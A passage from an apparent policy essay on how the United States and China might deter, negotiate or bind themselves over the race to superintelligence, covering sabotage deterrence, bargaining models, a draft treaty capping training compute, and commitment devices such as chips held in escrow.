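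They also argue that a line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, and no rival has tested them by shutting down the power grid. Delaney similarly points out that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nothing would happen.

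These comparisons are weaker than they look. A blackout or an aircraft in foreign airspace is a distinct event, even if the response to it is uncertain. AI takes over research gradually, and a company whose agents did almost all the work could keep a few people to approve the results and insist that its research was not autonomous. Rivals would be unsure whether anyone had crossed the line, as well as what the response would be.

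The line might also come too late. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that fully automated research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that if those projections are wrong, inspections could help states enforce an earlier limit with a wider margin of safety. An earlier limit would give more warning, but it would also forbid more of the research that companies want to do, so states would be less willing to accept it.

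### What a delay is worth

Rehman and colleagues object that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it, so it might as well race and hope that the sabotage fails. Mazarr adds that a state might hope to reach superintelligence before the attack and use it to prevent the attack, in which case the threat would be a reason to hurry.

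This objection is strongest if the state gets nothing in return for holding back. Suppose winning is worth 100, racing subtracts 10 from the state's payoff whatever the outcome, and a state whose attempt is sabotaged wins nothing. If holding back is worth nothing, racing makes sense unless the chance of sabotage is above 90%. But if holding back is part of an agreement worth 60, as in the earlier game between two states, racing makes sense only if the chance of sabotage is below 30%. A moderately effective threat of sabotage could therefore support an agreement even though it would not prevent racing by itself.

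Hendrycks and Khoja want to postpone superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement with better inspections. They don't claim that sabotage would stop it forever. They add that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a determined rival, which would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If the rival ignored every warning and kept fortifying its project, other states would at least know its intentions.

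If each attack delayed a rival's project by six months, a three-year delay would take six successful attacks, and the victim would learn from each one. Hendrycks and Khoja think that rivals could also block the supply of advanced chips for months or years, which would help prolong the delay. But those rivals often depend on the same supply chain.

Even one short delay could help the attacker a lot if it used the time to catch up. Six months would be enough to close a gap like the one between American and Chinese models. But sabotage is also most likely to start a wider conflict when it is used this way. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own. He thinks the United States would be more willing to negotiate if China was ready to slow down too.

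### How far it might escalate

Rehman and colleagues think threats of sabotage could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the larger threats. Each has hundreds of AI-related targets, and he thinks neither could hit all those in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, so an attack on it could appear to have broader aims than the attacker intended.

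A state following MAIM would not need to destroy every target, since only a few sites can train the most advanced models. But a small attack may do too little, and a large one is hard to distinguish from the start of a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They say that without cooperation, escalation between rational states is unavoidable. They also say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. They present MAIM as a way to make an existing danger more predictable. A rival that knows the escalation ladder can recognise an early step as a warning and has time to negotiate before the next one.

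That argument conflicts with another part of their case. Hendrycks and colleagues consider secret sabotage attractive partly because training runs often go wrong by themselves, so a victim may not realise it was sabotaged. But a victim that blames bad luck hasn't received a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can deter without anyone knowing who carried out an attack. This may be true of the general risk of sabotage, but not of a specific message from one government to another. Once states expect secret attacks, they may also blame rivals for ordinary failures.

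The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a similar weakness. Mazarr argues that the superpowers avoided direct war during the Cold War because each could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by attacking first. MAIM, by contrast, relies on attacking first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the two arrangements differ and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But China, unlike Iran, can threaten the United States with nuclear retaliation, so the Iranian case is a poor guide to how the United States and China would behave.

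Rehman and colleagues also object that threatening sabotage is coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja say it is self-defence, because a bid for total dominance is the real aggression. This disagreement matters because if the United States regards its project as ordinary commerce and China regards it as preparation for conquest, each will see itself as the victim when the first attack comes.

An agreement between two states might not prevent sabotage by a third. Under MAIM, a project is at risk if any capable rival finds it intolerable, so a leading state would have to satisfy all such rivals, including those outside the agreement. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China does, because Russia can't otherwise compete.

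### Making an attack less attractive

A state that fears sabotage can reduce the danger without a treaty. Mueller describes three ways, which correspond to denial, punishment and reassurance in deterrence theory.

Denial means making an attack likely to fail. A state can defend its data centres, hide them, or build enough spare capacity that losing one hardly matters. These measures don't depend on anyone believing a promise or a threat. But the state has to pay for them in advance, and they may slow its own research. They can also fail if one weak point remains, since the attacker will look for it. And they do little to deter attacks that cost almost nothing, because an operation that would gain 100 times its cost is worth trying at any chance of success above 1%.

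Mueller includes a more aggressive form of denial, in which a state attacks its rival's weapons before the rival can use them. Such an attack could start the war the state was trying to avoid.

Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate against an attacker. The United States and China already have powerful armed forces, so threatening retaliation costs them less than protecting every laboratory. Mueller thinks it should deter large attacks, because even a small chance of nuclear war is frightening. It is less effective against small attacks, because nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a damaged training run, and because a state can't punish an attacker it can't identify.

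A threat to retaliate in kind may also be too weak to deter an attack. A state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI projects if it could destroy its rival's better ones first. Mueller concludes that retaliation would probably have to damage more than just the attacker's AI industry, but the attacker is less likely to believe a harsher threat.

Reassurance can discourage an attack by making peace look better to the potential attacker. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders saw no acceptable future without war. A Chinese government that expected to lose everything in the race to AGI might feel the same. To reassure China, the United States could offer technology, joint projects between companies or more openness about its aims. It could even deliberately leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable to attack,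 so that China would know it could respond if the United States behaved badly.

Reassurance is slow, because foreign governments notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. Benefits can also stop. Mueller therefore prefers rewards that continue only as long as the other side behaves well. (How a state can bind itself to promises of this kind is a separate problem.)

The three approaches can interfere with each other. A state can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure its rival. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also make it more dangerous. Mueller finds some measures with few drawbacks, such as better ways to identify who carried out a cyberattack. Spare capacity is another, since it threatens nobody, although private companies may not want to pay for it.

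Two RAND proposals from 2026 build on denial. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should aim to get through the transition to AGI without a disaster, whoever develops AGI first. To do so, it would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI made possible. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it. Mueller says in RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026) that a country which sees the race as winner-takes-all tends to neglect how to keep it stable.

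Defences against new weapons may matter more than protected data centres. A state that is confident it could survive a rival's AGI expects to lose less by coming second, so it has less reason to race or attack and can wait for better evidence about what its rival is doing.

Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, adds a formal American commitment not to attack China's AI programme, and he would like China to make the same promise. He also wants the United States to invest enough in AI to avoid falling far behind. He admits that the promises would carry little weight at first, because the two countries trust each other so little.

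These plans conflict with MAIM over whether to protect data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable and consider heavy fortification provocative, while Mazarr wants to disperse and harden them. Delaney suggests that someone who favours MAIM might not even want American companies to adopt the strictest cybersecurity, because rivals that can see inside a project are less likely to bomb it.

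The right choice depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would change the balance of power. Mazarr expects it to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one state control over the rest. If he is right, resilience gives both sides time to adapt. But if an intelligence explosion could bring dominance within a year, China would fear a well-protected American project, and efforts to protect it better would encourage China to strike before the defences were finished. The forecasts of November 2026 make this second case harder to dismiss than when Mazarr wrote.

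### Negotiate or hide?

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to lead to agreements. Governments won't let foreigners inspect their data centres without a strong reason, and avoiding sabotage would be one. An agreement to stop dangerous research would also need a way to deal with cheats, and the threat of sabotage would provide it. Delaney similarly thinks that if China was worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

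The threatened state could instead work in secret. In the example based on Debs and Monteiro's theory, secrecy was worthwhile if the chance of detection was below about 43%. That makes it a bad choice for a state that needs a huge new data centre, but a good one for a state that has found a better training method and can use the chips it already owns. The same threat could therefore encourage a state to negotiate about its hardware and hide its software. Hiding would become easier if better algorithms reduced the amount of hardware that superintelligence required.

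Openness is also risky, because the information that shows a rival that a project is harmless may help the rival attack it later. A state will therefore open its data centres only if it believes that doing so will keep them safe. Its rival can't easily guarantee that, because it is harder to make a believable promise not to carry out a threat than to make the threat.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a model in which states first decide how closely to oversee their own AI companies, then repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to others that it is keeping an agreement. As in the repeated games described earlier, the threat of punishment deters less as AGI gets closer.

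A threat of sabotage is most likely to lead to negotiations if it is made early, while the most advanced AI still needs large, visible data centres and there is time to punish a state that cheats. Close to an intelligence explosion, a threat alone would more likely push the rival to continue its research in secret, because a state that hid its work for a few months might never have to negotiate. For the threat to help at that stage, the rival would also need an offer that made it safer to keep its programme visible than to hide it.

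## What rivals could agree on before the outcome is known

A rising state can offer money or technology to reassure its rival, but Powell showed that such offers can fall short when power shifts quickly. The rising state could also offer to give up some of its future power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why states don't do this whenever a shift in power threatens to start a war.

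### Trading power itself

In Chadefaux's model, two states divide a territory in each of two periods. They also divide military resources, which are useless in themselves but determine each state's chance of winning a war in the next period. Chadefaux proved that if the states can bargain over both, they never fight, however large or sudden the shift in power would otherwise have been. A rising state that gives up resources in the first period can't demand as much in the second, so its rival doesn't have to trust its good intentions.

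The rising state may be able to prevent an attack without giving up all of its gain in power. In the earlier example, where fighting would destroy 20% of what was at stake, no credible concession could prevent an attack if the rising state's chance of winning was sure to jump from 40% to 95%. If it held its chance of winning to about 68%, the largest concession it could credibly promise would be just enough to prevent an attack, and it would keep about half of its gain. But if its rival expected it to bargain as hard as possible afterwards, it would have to stop at about 43%.

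States have made deals of this kind. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries, which any of them would have needed for a war, under a common authority. Germany's economy could still grow, and its neighbours would have early warning if it began to rearm. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than the record suggests, because a state that expects a hostile reaction may quietly decide not to build up its forces.

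### Chips, training runs and research speed

Chips are easier to trade than most sources of power in AI. Negotiators can count them, divide them in any proportion, and have them shipped or destroyed. Knowledge is harder to give up, because researchers won't forget a better training method. Chadefaux thinks this is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because knowledge mostly gives a state power in combination with material things, so a state that knows more can compensate by giving up more equipment.

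In AI, the compensation would have to grow every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. A state that promised to keep its AI at today's level would have to shrink its largest training runs by about two-thirds each year. If AI doubled the pace of these improvements, the yearly cut would have to be about eight-ninths. If the state promised only to hold its number of chips steady, power would keep shifting.

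Negotiators can set a limit on training runs at any number of operations, but capability may not rise smoothly with size. A state's first nuclear weapon, for example, changes its power so abruptly that there may be no suitable concession between having one and having none. If a slightly larger training run produced an AI that could automate research, a limit just above that threshold would leave the rival in danger, while a limit far below it might weaken the rising state so much that it would have reason to fear the future instead.

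Research speed is even harder to trade, because it brings income as well as power. In Chadefaux's basic model, a state that gives up weapons loses only power. An AI company that slows its research also loses sales, and its country may lose medical advances and economic growth. Chadefaux shows that when the same thing provides both wealth and power, states may fight if one cares more about the future than the other. The declining state asks for a large concession now to be safe later, and an impatient rising state refuses.

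Suppose the rising state loses 3 by slowing down this year and gains a later peace worth 4. It will slow down if it counts later benefits at 95% of their value, because the peace is then worth 3.8, but not if it counts them at half, because the peace is then worth only 2. Chadefaux suggests that autocratic leaders are probably more patient than democratic ones, which would make a declining autocracy and a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. China and the United States would fit that description if the United States led an intelligence explosion. But he warns that nobody can observe patience directly, so his suggestion is weak evidence about how either state would behave.

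Politics at home can also block a deal. In 1930 an attacker tried to assassinate Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed a treaty limiting the navy. Many right-wing politicians and much of the army saw the treaty as treason. Even if a leader gets a deal accepted, a successor may abandon it.

A state's other rivals are a further problem. If China limited its AI to satisfy the United States, it would also become weaker relative to any neighbour that had promised nothing. In Chadefaux's three-state model, this disadvantage can be so large that a state would rather fight one rival than weaken itself against another. The model leaves out alliances, though, and an agreement that bound all three states might avoid the problem.

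### Five kinds of deal

Rivals could agree to stop or slow AI development, to stay level with each other, to share the benefits of AI, or to divide future resources. A deal removes the reason for a preventive attack only if it changes who will be powerful. Otherwise it only compensates the side that will be weaker for accepting the shift in power, and the stronger side may later stop providing that compensation.

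| Deal | Who gains most | Main cost | Effect on the shift in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | States that are behind, and everyone if superintelligence would be uncontrollable | The leader's advantage, and the benefits of better AI | Removes it while the halt lasts |
| Cap on pace | Anyone who needs time to adapt or to make AI safe | Slower growth and lower profits | Slows it, but may preserve the leader's advantage |
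| Level capabilities | The follower | The leader's advantage | Removes it, but leaves the danger of losing control |
| Shared benefits | The follower, and countries without advanced AI | Part of the leader's income | Compensates for it |
| Divided future resources | Both rivals, if neither knows who would win | The chance of taking everything | Compensates for it |

### A draft agreement to halt

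Katzke and Futerman think a halt should cover only projects aimed at superintelligence. States would refuse to restrict AI in general, because armies and economies depend on it and its military uses look much like its civilian ones. No economy depends on superintelligence yet, so states would have less to lose by giving it up. A halt this narrow would be difficult because the same companies, and often the same data centres, serve ordinary customers and develop the most advanced models.

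Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under their draft agreement, developers could freely train models using up to 10²² operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and all new training above 10²⁴ would be illegal. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a lower ceiling of 10²³ for post-training, which refines a model after its main training.

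These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by one estimate about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. People could keep using existing models, and the authorities could make exceptions for specialised systems, such as medical ones.

The draft also requires owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Running at half its maximum speed, a cluster of 16 chips would take roughly four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so one small hidden cluster would pose little threat.

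Better algorithms could change that, so the draft restricts research as well as hardware, including work on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to spread training across many sites. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden leaps than about steady progress, which gives warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress at once.

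A council, at first just the United States and China, would make the main decisions unanimously, so each would have a veto. A technical body would monitor chips and adjust the thresholds. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. Members could impose sanctions on anyone who tried to build it and, as a last resort, attack the project. The draft therefore combines MAIM's threat of sabotage with rules a state can follow to avoid an attack.

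The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean giving up the American lead and many benefits of better AI, and that governments weren't worried enough in 2025 to accept it. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. The draft is attractive to a state that is behind even without that argument, because it stops the leader from pulling away.

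The November 2025 paper argued that its plan would work technically if states adopted it at once. The plan has probably become less effective since then. If training efficiency triples each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in late 2026 could produce a better model than DeepSeek-R1. The paper also warned that once AI could do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as the training of new ones. METR's finding that AI use explained most of Anthropic's acceleration suggests that this point is close, if it hasn't already passed.

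### A slower race, or a more equal one

Slowing down requires less of the leader. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how much the best AI improved each year. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they were better at monitoring AI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

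If everyone obeys the same speed limit, a country that is six months behind stays at least six months behind, but it can draw level if the leader waits at a ceiling. A ceiling therefore offers the declining state much more than a speed limit does, and requires the leader to give up more.

Amodei doesn't want China to catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports tighter chip export controls and says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Global Times, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Reuters' *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Bargaining theory supports part of the newspaper's complaint. Under a slowdown that protects the American lead, China would have to accept the same decline over a longer period, and even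 slow shifts in power can lead to preventive attacks.

Negotiators would also have to choose what to limit. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China cap the gigawatts of new data centres, on the grounds that recursive self-improvement needs huge additions of capacity. This cap is simple but misses progress from better algorithms. Pachocki prefers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which would capture some of that progress. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that perplexity ignores improvements from post-training and that scores are hard to compare between developers. A state could therefore stay within either limit while its AI became much more powerful.

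Rivals could also agree to let AI advance as long as neither gets ahead. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the two powers grow in proportion and each retaliates if the other grows too fast. As with the repeated games described earlier, this works only if both are patient and neither can win with a single breach. Each must also be able to tell how strong the other is, which would be hard if the gains came from secret improvements in software.

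The leader would also have to wait or share its technology, and sharing would put dangerous AI in more hands. One way to share is through a joint project. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that governments could create a project that absorbed many existing ones. Like the coal and steel authority, a joint project would make it harder for one country to gain power alone. But each partner would worry that another might copy the results or seize the project.

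### Insurance against losing

Sharing the benefits of AI does less to change the balance of power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes both a ban on the largest training runs and worldwide access to the benefits of safe AI. The benefits might persuade more countries to accept the ban, but without the ban the leading country would grow stronger and could later stop sharing.

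The most ambitious agreement rivals could make in advance is to divide future resources. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the United States and China should consider this before they know who would win the race. The two states can insure each other against losing only while either could still lose.

Suppose a share *x* of the future is worth √*x* to each state, so that each additional share adds less value than the one before. The whole future is worth 1, and a quarter of it is worth ½. If the winner takes everything and a state has a 50% chance of winning, racing is also worth ½ to it, so it would accept a guaranteed 25% instead. If its rival is in the same position, their minimum demands add up to 50%, which leaves half of the future to bargain over.

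In general, a state that sees its chance of winning as *p* demands at least *p*². If both agree on the odds, some deal is possible until the result is certain, but they gain less from it as the odds become more uneven:

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum | Follower's minimum | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
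| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Once the winner is known, that state has no selfish reason to make a deal. Even before then, waiting usually shrinks the gains from a deal. If the odds are even today and will be 90 to 10 in a year, with either state equally likely to be ahead, the part left to bargain over will fall from 50% to 18% whichever state is ahead. Forethought proves a similar result for its model, where states care about how many times larger their resources become. The state that is behind has more reason to hurry, but it can offer the leader better terms in return for settling early.

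Overconfidence can make any deal impossible. If both states think they have a 90% chance of winning, each demands 81%, and no split can satisfy them. Two equally confident states can reach a deal only if each puts its chance at about 71% or less. If one is 90% confident, the other must put its chance below about 44%. States that fear a total loss more can reach a deal despite greater disagreement about their chances. In Forethought's model, an even split would still satisfy two such states if each were 92% confident.

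President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins", Reuters reported. A government that believes both claims has little reason to agree in advance to protect whichever side loses. A government that mainly wants to be first may refuse such an agreement even if it thinks each side is equally likely to win, because an equal share of the future wouldn't make it first.

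A shared risk of disaster can offset some overconfidence. In the √*x* example, suppose each state still thinks it has a 90% chance of winning if the race ends safely, but both see a 22% chance of a disaster that leaves them with nothing. Each then puts its chance of a safe victory at about 70% and would accept a 49% share. They can now agree on an even split, though each still thinks it is ahead.

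All these figures assume that the two states can bind the winner before the race is decided. Forethought considers such a deal one of the most valuable early agreements but also the hardest to achieve.

### The case for waiting

An early deal may be a bad one. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people had no experience of stock markets and were struggling with hyperinflation, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to a small group of insiders. Forethought uses this case to show how people can give something up before they understand its value. A government negotiating in 2026 over resources in space might know as little about them as the Russians knew about their vouchers.

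The people who sign an agreement might also hold values that they or their successors later reject. If powerful AI enforced the agreement, a mistake in it could become permanent.

A shorter agreement would limit the damage. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. Forethought suggests that an early deal could cover only resources that states are likely to use within about 20 years. It also suggests capping the share of future resources that people can commit in private deals, perhaps at 10%. Two states could adopt a similar cap. But when a short agreement ends, the stronger state will get better terms, so both sides may race to be stronger by then.

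The risk of a mistake is a stronger objection to dividing future resources than to halting AI development, because states might never be able to reverse the division. They can lift a halt if they learn that it was unnecessary, though they can't recover the lost time. A halt also keeps the outcome uncertain for longer, so states still have a reason to insure against losing. They could therefore stop or slow down first and use the time to negotiate over resources.

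MIRI also proposes that the United States and China begin with small commitments. They would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. This would give them practice in working together, but each stage takes time, and under the forecasts of 2026 there may not be enough.

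### Who has to agree

The United States could slow its AI development without anyone's agreement, at least briefly. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. *America First*, published in the newsletter mtslive, questions whether China could overtake the United States. If Chinese developers progress mainly by copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too and give the United States more time. But that would not reassure China about what would happen when the pause ended.

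The companies have to take part, because they decide which models to train. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security reasons. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of this pause as a reason for common standards. Anthropic delayed the main training of new models by six weeks, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026).

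These pauses show that companies can act faster than treaty negotiators, but company pauses can't settle the matter between states. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on standards, and their governments would approach authoritarian states afterwards. He says some cooperation between companies would be legally difficult without government support, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he sets out principles for legislation. Even if every American company agreed to slow down, China would still have to worry that a future president would order them to speed up.

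Other countries matter more the longer an agreement lasts. Scher and colleagues expect that the next closest developer would catch up with the United States and China in a couple of years without worldwide enforcement. They think the two powers could persuade most countries to join by offering security and access to AI or by threatening sanctions. MIRI argues elsewhere that a halt could work without every country, as long as the participating countries controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

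Washington and Beijing would need help from Taiwan and the Netherlands to control the supply of AI chips. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC's machines come from the Dutch company ASML. Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore ask for something in return, at least until China could make comparable chips itself.

Countries without such leverage could lose out in a deal between those that have it. Russia's victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria so much that war with Russia seemed likely. As Chadefaux recounts, the great powers restored the balance in 1772 by taking territory from Poland and giving Austria a share. If the United States and China divided the future between them, other countries would have good reason to fear the same treatment.

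## Making promises that survive a shift in power

A deal to divide the future is worth little if the winner can ignore it. The hardest case is a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and promises not to use it against others. Patell and Guest study how the United States could make such a promise believable. Under a policy they call restraint, the United States would not threaten the survival of other countries even if its AI made that easy, but it could keep its lead and continue to outgrow its rivals. They see restraint as a way to protect Americans from a preventive attack, so it would be worth adopting even if the government didn't care about China's safety.

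The promise would have to cover private companies too. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat leading players of the board game Go. The military writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Strong states have had trouble with promises like this before. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs, 2024) gives the example of Iraq, where Washington could not convince Saddam Hussein that he would be safe if he cooperated fully with weapons inspectors. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme, and in 2011 rebels with NATO support overthrew and killed him. When an American official proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, Kim Jong Un had reason to be sceptical.

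But Debs doubts that a promise the other side can't trust is enough to cause a war. In his model, a weaker state that expects its rival to demand more later asks for more now. War is more likely when the stronger state thinks one fight would probably defeat its opponent for good, so that it would never have to make concessions again. The two states in this model keep the same relative strength. If power is shifting quickly, asking for more now may not be enough, because the rising state can hand over only so much at the start, as Powell showed.

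### Why the promise is hard to believe

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that the gains from dominance may outgrow any penalty that states agree on today. Suppose a country puts up a tenth of its annual output as a guarantee of good behaviour, and its economy then grows by 30% a year for a decade. The guarantee would then be worth about 0.7% of its annual output.

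The other obstacle, the type shift problem, is the risk that a well-meaning government later becomes aggressive. No government has ever held a decisive strategic advantage, so a government's past moderation is weak evidence of how it would behave with one. The two obstacles also make each other worse, because a penalty has to deter a future president who may want dominance more than the current one does, at a time when dominance is worth more.

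### Putting a price on the promise

Governments often make their intentions believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, which sorts these costs by when a state incurs them and whether its later behaviour affects their size.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Possible example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge | Nobody may impose a large enough penalty |
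| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI follow rules | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Over time, whatever it does later | A permanent budget for the same research | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds | The assets may be worth less than dominance |

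A simple game based on the paper's appendices shows why sunk costs reveal so little. State A will soon gain a decisive advantage over State B. Dominating B is worth nothing to A if A is restrained and 100 if A is aggressive. B doesn't know which kind of state A is. B can attack now, in which case each state loses 20, or wait and lose 100 if A is aggressive.

Suppose B will wait only if A first burns some money. A restrained state would burn up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would burn up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also get the chance to dominate B later. An aggressive state would therefore burn any amount that a restrained one would, so the payment doesn't show B which kind of state A is. Spreading the payments over several years doesn't help, since A owes them whether or not it keeps its promise.

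The result is different if A is penalized only for breaking its promise. With a penalty of 50, an aggressive state would still promise restraint, wait for its advantage and gain a net 50 by using it. With a penalty above 100, it would do better to keep the promise, so B could rely on the promise without knowing whether A is aggressive. If superintelligence then raised the value of dominance to 1,000, a penalty only slightly above 100 would be far too small to deter an aggressive state.

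In their threshold for attack, described earlier, Patell and Guest assume that a government that turned aggressive would break the promise. But in their game, a penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive state would also restrain a peaceful state that turned aggressive. A change of leaders is therefore dangerous mainly if the penalty was too small to begin with, or if the new leaders value dominance more than the negotiators expected.

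### Pledges and laws

A president who breaks a public pledge may lose support at home and trust abroad. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments can refuse to cooperate in future, but that matters less to a country that no longer needs them. Breaking the pledge would still have a downside, because the United States might prefer being a rich and admired country to ruling the world by force. Patell and Guest doubt that this alone would make a pledge believable.

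Congress could make a pledge harder to break by requiring the president to consult it before a first strike, but it would have to word the law carefully. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never passed, counted a combat operation as significant only if members of the armed forces took part and it lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. A similar definition might not cover a strike with AI-designed weapons, which might be over much sooner and involve no soldiers.

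Secret operations are even harder to control. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can tell only a small group of congressional leaders about a covert action, and can keep the wider intelligence committees uninformed beyond 180 days by stating that the circumstances still apply. Congress could remove that exception. It could also stop the Pentagon from using its most restrictive form of secrecy for weapons that AI helped create.

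Each of these changes would give more people a chance to object, though a rival might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were close. Ordinary diplomacy doesn't have this drawback. Private assurances prove little because they are easy to give insincerely, but regular meetings let a rival check whether American aims are changing.

### Assets in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. This avoids relying on voters or allies to punish a breach. But if the United States got its assets back on a fixed date, it could attack the next day. It would probably not agree to give them up permanently.

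Patell and Guest suggest computer chips as a way around this. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet, so it would never need to bring them home. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

A rival could count the chips in the host country, but would also have to know how many the United States had elsewhere. If a fifth of American compute were abroad, losing it would leave the other four-fifths available for a war. The United States would also have to keep sending new chips as the old ones became obsolete. (For other assets, Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy, or could include historical artefacts, which AI can't make more plentiful.)

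A country with a decisive advantage might take its assets back by force. This would be harder if the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, because the United States would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time. But a host that acts this quickly may act on a false alarm, and it could not return destroyed chips as it could seized ones.

An automatic penalty would make this problem worse. Patell and Guest imagine a device that cuts the power to important American military data centres if it detects an American first strike. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return if a participant reported a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. If the device had an override, a dominant United States might find a way to use it, but without one, a rival might fake the evidence of a strike to shut down American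 defences.

### Taking the option away

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which make breaking a promise costly, from "hard" ones, which make it impossible. For example, an army that burns its boats can't retreat even if it later wants to. Patell and Guest call hard commitments of this kind foreclosure guarantees.

A perfect guarantee would solve both the power shift problem and the type shift problem, since it wouldn't matter how much a future government wanted dominance. But a rival would have to be sure that the AI systems it knew about couldn't help to dominate it, and that there were no others. (How it could inspect them is a separate problem.)

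Mistakes would also be harder to correct. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI that can bind its owner may leave no way out in a crisis, and may also make extortion easier. A government could use the same ability to make threats it cannot back out of. Patell and Guest add that once rivals knew the United States could bind itself, they might pressure it to promise much more than respect for their sovereignty.

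### AI that lacks dangerous abilities

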